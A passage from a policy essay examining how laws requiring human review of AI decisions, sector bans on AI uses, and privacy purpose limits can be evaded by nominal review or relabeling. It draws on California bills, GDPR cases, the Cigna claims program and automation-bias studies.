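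The reviewer's duties also shrank. SB 7 required the reviewer to compile and review any other relevant information. An early version of SB 947 went further, requiring a reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever a system even assisted with a decision, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Under that wording, which was later dropped, the reviewer in the warehouse example would have had to look beyond the scanner log.

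### Doctors, lawyers and teachers

California passed several other human-decision laws in 2026, and they give the person different roles. AB 1979, which covers clinical decisions, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* (2026). It bars hospitals and clinics from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that requires a license. When AI informs a patient's care, hospitals and clinics must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment", according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026).

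A stricter April draft would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output and that the professional actually exercised independent judgment, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The final wording is much harder to breach, because a doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading it still has the ability to disagree.

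Clinicians' sense that they are free to disagree also depends on what happens to them afterwards. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) recounts that Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which addressed protection for those who override a system. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version would have barred employers from retaliating, and barred AI developers and users from defending a lawsuit by blaming a health worker who had failed to override the system. Without such protection, a nurse with the legal authority to overrule the software can still have good reasons never to do so.

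California's SB 574 forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI. Before the bill passed, Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) complained that nobody could tell what "delegate" meant. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) says that lawyers may not fully hand over core work such as drafting briefs. According to Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight thinks AI can still help with drafting and research as long as the lawyer remains responsible for the judgment. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) expected the ban to do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool.

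SB 574 has a second rule that is much easier to enforce. A court filing may not contain any citation that a responsible lawyer hasn't personally verified, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) describes a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on AI errors. If a brief cites a case that doesn't exist, the other side can find out in minutes, and the lawyer can hardly claim to have checked. But a correct citation doesn't prove that anybody looked it up.

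California regulates who holds teaching jobs. AB 2148 requires employees and contractors in public schools to be natural persons from January 2027, and California Assembly's *AB 2148 (Muratsuchi)* (2026) lists counselors, nurses and principals among them. SB 928 does the same for faculty at California State University, following similar laws for community colleges, according to Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*. An inspector can check compliance against a staff list, but a human teacher may still hand out lessons AI wrote and marks AI gave. AB 2148 would originally also have banned relying on AI-generated information for employment decisions, but legislators narrowed it because of concerns about implementation, EdSource's *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026) reports.

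### "Solely" in the European courts

Europe has argued about the word "solely" for longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorize.

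European privacy regulators wrote in guidelines finalized in 2018 that a firm can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, they wrote, and should consider all the relevant data. They thus rejected a literal reading of Article 22, under which it stops applying as soon as an employee clicks "approve".

The EU's Court of Justice addressed a different way of avoiding Article 22 in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA about her score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say that it had made no decision,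 the bank could say that its loan officer had made it, and Article 22 would not protect the applicant.

SCHUFA is a useful precedent for regulators because its test is what determined the outcome instead of who acted last, but it doesn't make the facts easier to establish. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal, and a regulator would normally have to get that kind of statistic from the bank.

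Two appeals in Amsterdam in April 2023 show how much the facts matter. Uber had dismissed several drivers for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. In 2021 a lower court had accepted that Uber's risk specialists investigated such flags, so the decisions weren't solely automated. The appeal court looked at what the specialists had actually done and found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had held a proper conversation with the drivers. In the parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court ordered Ola to disclose more about its automated processes, which included scoring drivers for fraud.

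The drivers, supported by a union and a data-rights group, won about two and a half years after they sued. In California, SB 947 would probably not cover them, because app companies there generally hire drivers as contractors.

Some newer rules write the European approach into their definitions. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Under California privacy agency rules that are separate from SB 947, human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. SB 947 leaves those rules in force for businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy act, so some large employers will have to meet a stricter standard for the reviewer than SB 947 imposes.

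### A doctor's name on 60,000 refusals

In 2019, the researcher Ben Wagner named the practice that worried the Amsterdam court "quasi-automation". It means including people as a "basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise automated process (quoted in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act*, 2026). He argued that rules written for fully automated decisions stop applying once a person is there to rubber-stamp them.

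SmarterArticles also describes a dispute at Amazon. In a 2018 letter about a dismissed warehouse worker in Baltimore, the company's lawyer wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the system. Both statements may well have been true. If so, the important number is how often supervisors overrode the system, which the published accounts don't include.

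Better numbers are available for Cigna, a large American health insurer, from an investigation published in March 2023 by ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization. It drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna had a program that compared each claim with a list of diagnoses for which it would pay for each test or treatment. When the two didn't match, the program queued the claim for refusal and a doctor signed off. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 in a single month. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors approved refusals in batches of 50, without opening the patients' files.

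Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process sped up payment for routine claims and denied nobody care, because the review took place after treatment. But patients could still receive the bill. ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected only about 5 percent of them to appeal, so appeals would have corrected few mistakes.

The program was a simple matching procedure, so human review can be nominal even without advanced AI. A rule about who makes the decision would not have caught this, because every refusal carried a licensed doctor's name. Since January 2025, California has required that a qualified professional make any decision to deny health coverage as medically unnecessary. To enforce such a requirement, a regulator has to know how the professional spends their working time.

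The table shows how much work 60,000 decisions a month would take, assuming that a full-time reviewer works about 160 hours.

| Time per decision | Hours a month | Full-time reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 seconds | 20 | One, for half a week |
| 30 seconds | 500 | 3 |
| 1 minute | 1,000 | 6 |
| 10 minutes | 10,000 | About 62 |

If doctors were paid $100 an hour, an invented and fairly modest wage, ten-minute reviews would cost $1 million a month and 1.2-second reviews would cost $2,000. A firm could reasonably spend less than ten minutes on simple claims, but the firm has the same temptation as the invented insurer, on a much larger scale.

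### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

A reviewer who takes the time to read the whole file may still accept whatever the machine recommends, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions couldn't prevent it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 percent to 46 percent, so experience reduced the effect but fell far short of eliminating it.

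A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others. The trial was small, but the doctors had just learned that AI advice can be wrong.

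Hiring reviewers can adopt an AI system's biases too. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants with simulated AI help. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI strongly favored one group, they followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) found a similar effect in reasoning puzzles. Access to an AI assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback didn't remove the effect.

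There is good evidence on the other side, some of it from real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff who hadn't been told about the fault were still less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

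Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that people didn't follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This weakens the idea that machines have a special authority over people, but it doesn't show that people check either kind of advice well.

The Allegheny staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, whereas the radiologists saw the same image that the AI had supposedly rated. That difference seems important, though I wouldn't put much weight on a comparison between two studies of such different work. It does fit the warehouse example, in which the reviewer can find the mistake only by looking somewhere that the system didn't.

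It is also unclear whether the law should require a reviewer at all. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. As systems improve, a mandatory reviewer may therefore make more decisions worse. A legislature could still want a reviewer to hear the employee's side or to be answerable for a dismissal. Those purposes are different from accuracy, and how often reviewers overrule the AI would be a poor measure of whether they are met.

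### What an inspector could measure

Time per case is the easiest measure. A very short time proves that nobody reviewed the case, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, though a longer time doesn't prove that the review was good. A firm could respond by telling reviewers to leave files open while they do something else, or by having the software delay the "approve" button. Payroll records are a useful check because they are harder to fake. If a firm makes 60,000 decisions a month and employs five reviewers who work 800 hours between them, they can't have spent more than 48 seconds on the average case, even if the screen logs show a longer time.

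The share of recommendations that reviewers overturn is more ambiguous. A very low share could mean that nobody is checking or that the system is very accurate. To tell which, an inspector needs an independent estimate of the error rate. Suppose the system recommends refusing 60,000 claims and is wrong on 2 percent of them, or 1,200. Reviewers who catch three-quarters of these mistakes will overturn 900 and leave 300. Reviewers who approve everything will leave all 1,200. If the inspector then reassesses 2,000 of the upheld refusals independently, he or she should find about 10 mistakes in the first case and about 40 in the second. At ten minutes per claim, this would take one inspector roughly two months.

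A firm that knows about this measure can set reviewers a quota of reversals, which they will fill with the smallest claims. It could also have the system refuse some obviously valid claims so that reviewers have something to overturn. The fresh sample exposes the quota tactic, because the serious mistakes are still there. It is less useful against the deliberate refusals, because reviewers really will have corrected them, so the inspector should also track the system's own refusal rate over time.

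Evidence from outside the system is closer to what the Amsterdam court looked for. An inspector could check whether the reviewer opened a file that the system hadn't used, phoned a supervisor or spoke to the employee. SB 947 doesn't require such evidence, because the reviewer may corroborate the output from the system's own data, but a lack of it could help show that the corroboration had no substance. A firm could game this check by automatically attaching a personnel file to every case or, more subtly, by having a second AI summarize "supporting information" from the same scanner log. The inspector would have to ask whether any of the evidence could have contradicted the recommendation.

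The inspector or an auditor can test the review itself by slipping cases with known mistakes into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, using machines that insert images of weapons into scans of ordinary luggage. A reviewer who approves everything will catch none of 100 planted cases, while one who reads the files should catch many, so even a rough result is informative. The firm must be able to cancel the planted cases before they affect anybody. This is simple for an invented claim but awkward for dismissals, because a reviewer in a small workplace knows who works there and would recognize an invented employee as fake.

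Firms can game this test by warning reviewers when it is about to happen or by teaching them what planted cases look like. The test can also mislead when nobody cheats, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. An inspector who plants many errors may make reviewers more alert than usual and so overestimate their normal performance. One who plants very few will get a more realistic result, but will need months to collect enough cases.

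## Sector bans and relabeling

Under a sector ban, inspectors don't have to judge how carefully a person reviewed a machine's decision. But the ban needs a boundary, which may depend on the kind of tool, the place or the purpose. Organizations can respond by moving work across that boundary or renaming it. For example, a company can relabel its therapy app as a wellness app, and a police department can ask a neighboring department to run a search.

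Most AI bans are too recent to show how often firms avoid them by relabeling. Labor law has a longer record, because employers have saved money for decades by changing what they call a job.

### Managers of first impressions

US federal law requires employers to pay one and a half times the normal rate for work beyond 40 hours a week, except to managers who earn a salary of at least a set amount, which was $455 a week until 2020. A receptionist who earned $455 for her first 40 hours and worked another 20 would cost her employer $341 a week in overtime. By making her a "front desk manager" on a weekly salary of $455, the employer could save nearly $18,000 a year, as long as nobody challenged the title.

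Cohen, Gurun and Ozel (2023), in *Too Many Managers*, looked for signs that firms do this. If employers hand out titles to avoid overtime, managerial titles should be much more common just above $455 than just below it. Daily Kos reports a 485 percent increase at that threshold in data from 2010 to 2018, and puts the cost to workers at around $4 billion a year. Some of the titles were hard to take seriously, such as "Director of First Impressions" and "Assistant Bingo Manager".

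The researchers then looked for the jump where it shouldn't appear, and found none at other salary levels, in five states that don't use the federal threshold, or among hourly workers at the same firms, who get overtime whatever their title. The practice was over 50 percent more common where state law protected workers less. The same company also used it more in states where it had more bargaining power.

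These comparisons don't fully rule out an innocent explanation. An employer paying a real manager $440 a week had good reason to raise the salary to $455, and such raises would also produce a jump at that point, only in salaried jobs and only where the federal threshold applied. But they wouldn't explain the bingo manager, or why firms with many managers just above the threshold were more likely to face federal enforcement later. The finding that firms relabel jobs therefore seems fairly secure, but the $4 billion figure seems less so.

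The Department of Labor has made clear that job titles do not decide who is exempt, according to National Law Review, so employers have to look at what each person does. In a case that Cohen and colleagues describe, store managers at the retailer Family Dollar said they worked 60 to 90 hours a week, mostly stocking shelves, running cash registers and cleaning, and spent only five to ten of those hours managing. A court awarded 1,424 of them $35 million, or about $24,600 each.

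Firms relabeled jobs even though the legal test was already based on substance. A title with no legal force can still help a firm avoid paying overtime if it stops people from asking questions. An employee who believes that managers don't get overtime has no reason to complain, and inspectors can't interview every manager. The clustering does give inspectors an easy way to choose whom to visit, since they can find it in job advertisements without entering a workplace.

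### Employees who become contractors

An employer can save money by relabeling an employee as an independent contractor, who generally has no right to a minimum wage, overtime or unemployment insurance. A 2000 study for the Department of Labor found that between 10 and 30 percent of audited employers had misclassified workers.

The courier company Dynamex treated its California drivers as employees until 2004, when it converted them all to contractors to save money. The drivers sued, and in 2018 the state's Supreme Court used their case to adopt what lawyers call the ABC test. The older test weighed about a dozen factors, which gave companies room to draft contracts that looked right. Under the ABC test, a worker counts as an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

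- A: the worker is free from its control, in practice as well as in the contract;
- B: the work falls outside the company's usual business;
- C: the worker has an independently established trade of the same kind.

Part B is the hardest to escape by relabeling. The court explained that a shop that calls in a plumber to fix a leak doesn't employ the plumber, but a clothing manufacturer that pays people to sew dresses at home from its cloth and patterns does employ them. A courier company that hires couriers is plainly like the clothing manufacturer.

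The test covered many people it was not meant to protect. After a 2019 law, AB 5, extended it, freelance journalists could submit only 35 pieces a year to one publication before they counted as employees, and Vox Media ended its contracts with about 200 of them. The legislature has since exempted dozens of occupations. Palagashvili and colleagues (2024), at the free-market Mercatus Center, estimated that self-employment in affected occupations fell by about 10 percent and that total employment also fell, so the lost contracts had not simply become jobs. The pandemic began two months after AB 5 took effect, which makes any such estimate shaky.

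Uber, Lyft and other app companies, the law's main targets, won an exemption through Proposition 22, a ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors. They spent over $200 million on it, and voters approved it in November 2020. A firm has a stronger reason to change the law when it can't escape a definition by relabeling.

### From AI counselor to self-care chatbot

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, two months after Nevada. By November 2026, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont also had bans, bringing the total to seven states, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

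Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions or make treatment decisions by itself. The law firm Baker Botts calls this a bright line, which is mostly accurate for licensed therapists.

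It is much less clear whether the act covers an app. The act defines therapy by function, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Taken literally, that could include a meditation app. But the act exempts self-help materials that don't "purport to offer" therapy, so whether an app is covered may depend on how the company describes it. Nevada's law also addresses both function and description. It forbids AI providers to offer systems programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care "if provided by a natural person", and separately forbids them to claim that their systems can do it (DLA Piper, 2025).

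*People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) describes how companies responded in different ways. Ash, an AI therapy app, blocked users in Illinois and showed them a message urging them to complain to their legislators. Earkick, whose chatbot appears as a cartoon panda, kept operating there but changed the description on its website from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Shastri reports no matching change to the chatbot, so this is a fairly pure case of relabeling.

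Earkick's founders had at first avoided calling the panda a therapist, but adopted the word after users put it in their reviews, so that the app would appear in searches. Dropping the word presumably loses the company some customers. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* counted some 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store in March. Many of their developers used "therapy" as a marketing term but stated in small print that the apps could not diagnose or treat anything. One of these apps, OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat, had been downloaded over 100,000 times.

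The "wellness" label also helps firms avoid federal review. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease is not a medical device under US law, so its maker doesn't need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The exemption depends on the product's intended use. The FDA updated its guidance in January 2026 but did not specifically address AI products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), and it remains uncertain whether the exemption covers wellness chatbots.

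General chatbots are a much larger gap in many state laws, which don't cover ChatGPT because OpenAI doesn't market it for therapy. OpenAI engineers told Tom Insel, a former head of the National Institute of Mental Health, that 5 to 10 percent of the company's roughly 800 million users relied on ChatGPT for mental health support, KFF Health News reports. That is 40 to 80 million people, far more than any therapy app has. Ash complained that Illinois had banned apps like its own but not the chatbots the state had meant to regulate. Ash has an interest in the matter, but its complaint is hard to dismiss. A ban that depends on marketing falls hardest on companies that say openly what their product is for, and these may include the most careful ones. Researchers at Dartmouth College ran a randomized trial of a chatbot called Therabot, with a person monitoring every conversation. Users' symptoms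 improved meaningfully compared with those of people who didn't use it. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the work, told Shastri that Illinois offers no clear way for a developer to show that such a product is safe.

Illinois enforces its act by investigating complaints. Mario Treto Jr., whose department is in charge, said he would look at "the letter of the law" but declined to discuss examples, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*. It was therefore unclear whether a disclaimer would be enough. Complaints are also a weak source of information, because users who like an unlicensed AI therapist won't report it. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, but the act doesn't define whether violations are counted per app, user or conversation. One app in KFF Health News' survey charged $690 a year, so a year's fees from 15 subscribers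 would cover the maximum fine for one violation.

States without a ban have used older laws. Texas and Pennsylvania, for example, pursued companies under consumer-protection and medical-licensing rules (Quartz, 2026). Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, partly because one character had given a false medical license number. A month later, reporters for Spotlight PA got false Pennsylvania license numbers from chatbots on five other sites (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). On some sites, reporters had to create the doctor by typing in a description. A rule on marketing is hard to apply when the customer writes the product's label, though a licensing rule may cover what the chatbot then tells people.

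Even a successful case may not bring in much money. Character.AI's owner was in bankruptcy by October 2026, when 40 attorneys general asked that any sale of the business protect users' private conversations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

Sometimes the dispute is over whether a tool uses AI at all. Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider, screens people for anxiety and depression with an online questionnaire that instantly recommends care. A health workers' union complained to California regulators that no clinician could be reviewing the answers so quickly. Kaiser replied that the tool "does not use AI to diagnose patients", according to CalMatters' *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (2026). The tool may follow fixed rules, like Cigna's claim-matching program, but patients would get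 the same instant recommendation either way. The union says Kaiser won't explain how the tool works, and it wasn't clear whether SB 903, a California bill on AI in mental health care, would apply to it.

### Inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned inferring emotions in workplaces and schools. The ban covers selling a system for this purpose as well as using one, and a breach can bring the Act's highest fines. Merchant writes that a growing number of companies are trying to read workers' emotions.

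Whether the ban applies depends on the kind of data. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban covers software that judges an employee's mood from how she types, but not from the words of her emails. An employer that wants to know which employees are angry can therefore substitute text analysis for voice analysis, and with modern language models may lose little accuracy.

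Vendors could also relabel emotion recognition as something the Act allows. The Act doesn't treat physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so employers can, for example, detect tired pilots and drivers. A vendor could sell a system that measures "fatigue" or "attention" and leave managers to infer mood from the results. The guidelines also allow call centers to track customers' emotions. Recordings of those calls include the employee's voice, so an inspector would have to find out whether anyone analyzes it for emotion too.

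The Commission reads the ban's medical and safety exceptions narrowly. It takes "safety" to mean protecting life and health, so an employer can't use that exception to justify looking for signs of nervousness to catch thieves. It also says that general monitoring of stress at work doesn't count as a medical use.

California's AB 1883 has a wider ban and a looser exception than EU law. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), employers may not use AI surveillance tools to recognize, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect data from the nervous system. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, so using these tools to infer mood from emails appears to be illegal too. But the act doesn't stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety", and it neither defines safety nor requires the tool to be necessary. An employer could argue that it looks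 for anger to prevent violence. Courts would have to decide whether to accept that argument, which probably wouldn't be available under EU law.

The penalty is up to $500 per violation. A call center that uses a banned tool on 200 employees could owe up to $100,000 if each employee counts as a violation, but no more than $500 if the tool counts as a single violation.

The version history in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that the bill was narrowed. Early drafts also restricted facial and gait recognition, and barred employers from using surveillance to infer religion, disability or veteran status. Later amendments removed these restrictions, allowed the Labor Commissioner to enforce the act rather than requiring it, and dropped the employee's express right to sue, although the bill still has a clause on penalties that an employee may recover.

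### Asking the department next door

San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and several other cities followed. The bans are clearly defined by the standards of AI law, because the technology does one recognizable thing. But police could still get facial recognition results from sources the bans didn't cover.

The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighboring department after their city's 2020 ban, and some appeared to have found a suspect. These numbers are small, but they include only requests that left a record reporters could obtain, and an officer can also make such a request by phone.

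San Francisco had already closed this legal gap with an ordinance that covers information obtained from facial recognition as well as the technology itself. The police department acknowledged that the requests had violated the ordinance, but the city imposed no consequences.

A private supplier can play the same role as a neighboring force. In 2022, New Orleans limited its police to using facial recognition to search for particular suspects in serious crimes. The Post reported in 2025 that officers had for about two years been getting automatic alerts from a nonprofit's network of more than 200 cameras, which scanned the face of everyone who walked past. The police did not own the cameras or run the software.

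### Reserving the word "nurse"

Some legislatures have regulated how AI tools are labeled but have mostly not restricted what the tools do. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2155* (2026), in force since June 2026, amends the nursing law so that only a licensed "human person" may practice as a registered nurse. WSNA (2026), the state nurses' association, explains that chatbots, hospital robots and automated triage tools may no longer present themselves as nurses or suggest that they provide nursing services. Oregon passed a similar law in 2025, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report*.

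Such a law does well on definition and observation. The label is public, so anyone can report a breach with a screenshot, and inspectors don't need the hospital's records. The law does badly on substitution if its purpose is to keep nurses employed. A hospital can rename its "AI nurse" a "virtual care guide" and have it ask the same patients the same questions. Nurses could argue that the software is practicing nursing without a license whatever it is called, but they would have to show which of its tasks only a nurse may do.

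A title law can serve the narrower purpose of letting patients know whether they are talking to a person. WSNA, the nurses' association, presents the bill only as a start, calling it foundational while the association works out the next steps in regulating AI in health care.

### A purpose that the provider writes down

The high-risk part of the EU's AI Act is the largest body of AI rules that depends on labels. The Act imposes duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight when a system's *intended purpose* is on a list that includes choosing job applicants, scoring credit and pricing life or health insurance. The intended purpose is the use the provider (roughly, the developer) specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The list doesn't mention ordinary claims handling, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the invented insurer's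 system.

It makes some sense to rely on the provider's description, because a developer can't foresee every use of its product. Since sales materials count, the developer also can't easily promise customers a hiring tool while telling regulators that it sells a filing system. Under the Act, a customer that changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, to a high-risk purpose becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. A small company that asks a chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore take on obligations designed for software developers, possibly without noticing.

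Under Article 6(3), a provider can also decide that a system whose purpose *is* on the list isn't high-risk. The system must not materially influence decisions, and it must only do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment. This exception never applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance at work.

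A program that copies dates and job titles from 500 applications into a table does preparatory work, and its provider could reasonably use the exception. If the provider adds a "relevance" column with scores from 1 to 10, the program is evaluating people and the exception should no longer apply. If the program instead lists the most promising applicants first, without showing a score, the effect on a busy recruiter may be nearly the same, but a provider might still call this organizing files.

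The provider makes this judgment itself before selling the system, but regulators can overrule it and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The provider must document its reasons, show them to regulators on request and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration in 2025, but the Council and Parliament kept it. Inspectors can therefore see in a public database which providers have exempted themselves, whereas employers in New York City have been able to decide privately that a law on hiring software doesn't cover them.

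No one knows how often providers will misclassify their systems, by mistake or on purpose. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German research group, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It judged 18 percent high-risk and 42 percent low-risk, and couldn't decide about the other 40 percent. The final text differs from the draft, but a provider whose system is in the unclear group will prefer the classification that is cheaper to comply with.

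Evidence from enforcement will take a while. The duties for listed purposes were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. The amendments did not postpone the emotion-inference ban.

### Drawing a firmer boundary

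Drafters have three main replies to relabeling, and each makes the rule cover some things that nobody wanted to restrict.

| Reply | Existing example | Who gets caught by accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define the activity by function | Nevada's comparison with a human professional | Providers of harmless tools that do something similar |
| Presume coverage unless the firm proves otherwise | California's ABC test | Firms that would be exempt but can't cheaply prove it |
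| Make the buyer liable for outsourced use | San Francisco's ban on using outside search results | Buyers who can't see how a supplier works |

A functional definition would cover Earkick's panda if it does what a counselor does, whatever the website calls it. But it would also cover ChatGPT. A state that applied the definition consistently would have to make OpenAI stop its chatbot from helping distressed people, including many with nobody else to ask. A poll that KFF Health News cites found that uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to use AI tools for mental health advice. Regulators will probably avoid this problem by targeting products that advertise themselves as therapy, which would make enforcement depend on the label again. A functional definition also works only if somebody examines the function, as the overtime cases show.

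Presuming coverage helps with that, because the firm has to produce the evidence. Suppose a state bans AI from claims handling and presumes that any software that touches a claim file is covered. Insurers in the state use 1,000 such programs, and the ban should cover 50 of them. If it costs $5,000 to prove that a program is exempt, the owners of the other 950 will spend $4.75 million or give up some useful software. These numbers are invented, but the burden will always be heaviest where covered uses are rare. A presumption is therefore better suited to a narrow setting with a high rate of evasion than to a whole economy. The AI Act's treatment of profiling is a milder version, which removes the exception for one risky feature and leaves the rest of Article 6(3) unchanged.

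Buyer liability addresses work that a firm moves to another firm. AB 1883 partly establishes it by counting both a labor contractor and its client as employers. The client could still argue that only the contractor "used" the emotion-reading software, so a stricter rule would forbid the client from benefiting from the results. SB 903 would have divided responsibility between licensed professionals and the employers or other entities that hire them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

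The drawback is that buyers become responsible for things they may be unable to check. A shop that hires a security company cannot inspect the company's software, and a police department may not know how a neighboring force identified a suspect. San Francisco's ordinance makes an allowance for information that a department receives without requesting it. A legislature could similarly limit a buyer's liability to what it knew or should have known, but buyers would then have a reason not to ask what tools were used. Large buyers can require suppliers to disclose their tools and accept audits, while small ones mostly have to take the contract they are offered.

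## Purpose limits in privacy law

Privacy law is the longest-running attempt to regulate how firms use something they already hold. Since 1970, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act has let companies obtain a person's credit report only for certain purposes, such as deciding on a loan, a job or a tenancy. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, included limits on the purposes for which personal data could be used in its 1980 privacy guidelines, and many legislatures have since adopted similar rules. These rules are hard to enforce, partly because firms usually have a good reason to keep the data they might misuse.

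### The compatibility test

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule covers any use of personal data, whereas Article 22 covers only automated decisions. A firm must specify its purposes when it collects the data. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) explain that the rule isn't a rigid ban on new purposes, because a firm can adopt one that passes a compatibility test. The firm has to consider five factors:

- how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one;
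- the context in which it collected the data;
- how sensitive the data is;
- what the new use could do to the people concerned;
- what safeguards, such as encryption, it will apply.

Suppose the invented insurer wants to train its AI system on ten years of claim files, which customers supplied so that it could settle their claims. Training a claims system is closely linked to settling claims, and removing customers' names would be a useful safeguard. But the files contain medical records, and the system might learn to refuse people with certain injuries. A lawyer could argue this either way. Using the files instead to find customers who would tolerate a price rise would probably fail the test. The GDPR also treats statistical work as compatible, but that exemption wouldn't help the insurer, because it doesn't cover results that a firm uses to make decisions about particular people.

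Helbing points out in *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* that passing the compatibility test doesn't by itself make the new use lawful. The firm applies the test before any regulator does, and it also writes the original purpose, so it has a reason to word it vaguely. AuditFront, a compliance vendor, advises firms to replace "improving our services" with something like "analysing feature usage patterns", which a regulator could at least check.

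Britain has removed some of the uncertainty by listing reuses that automatically count as compatible. The list includes safeguarding children and collecting tax, and ministers can extend it by regulation, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. Most commercial reuses must still pass a compatibility test.

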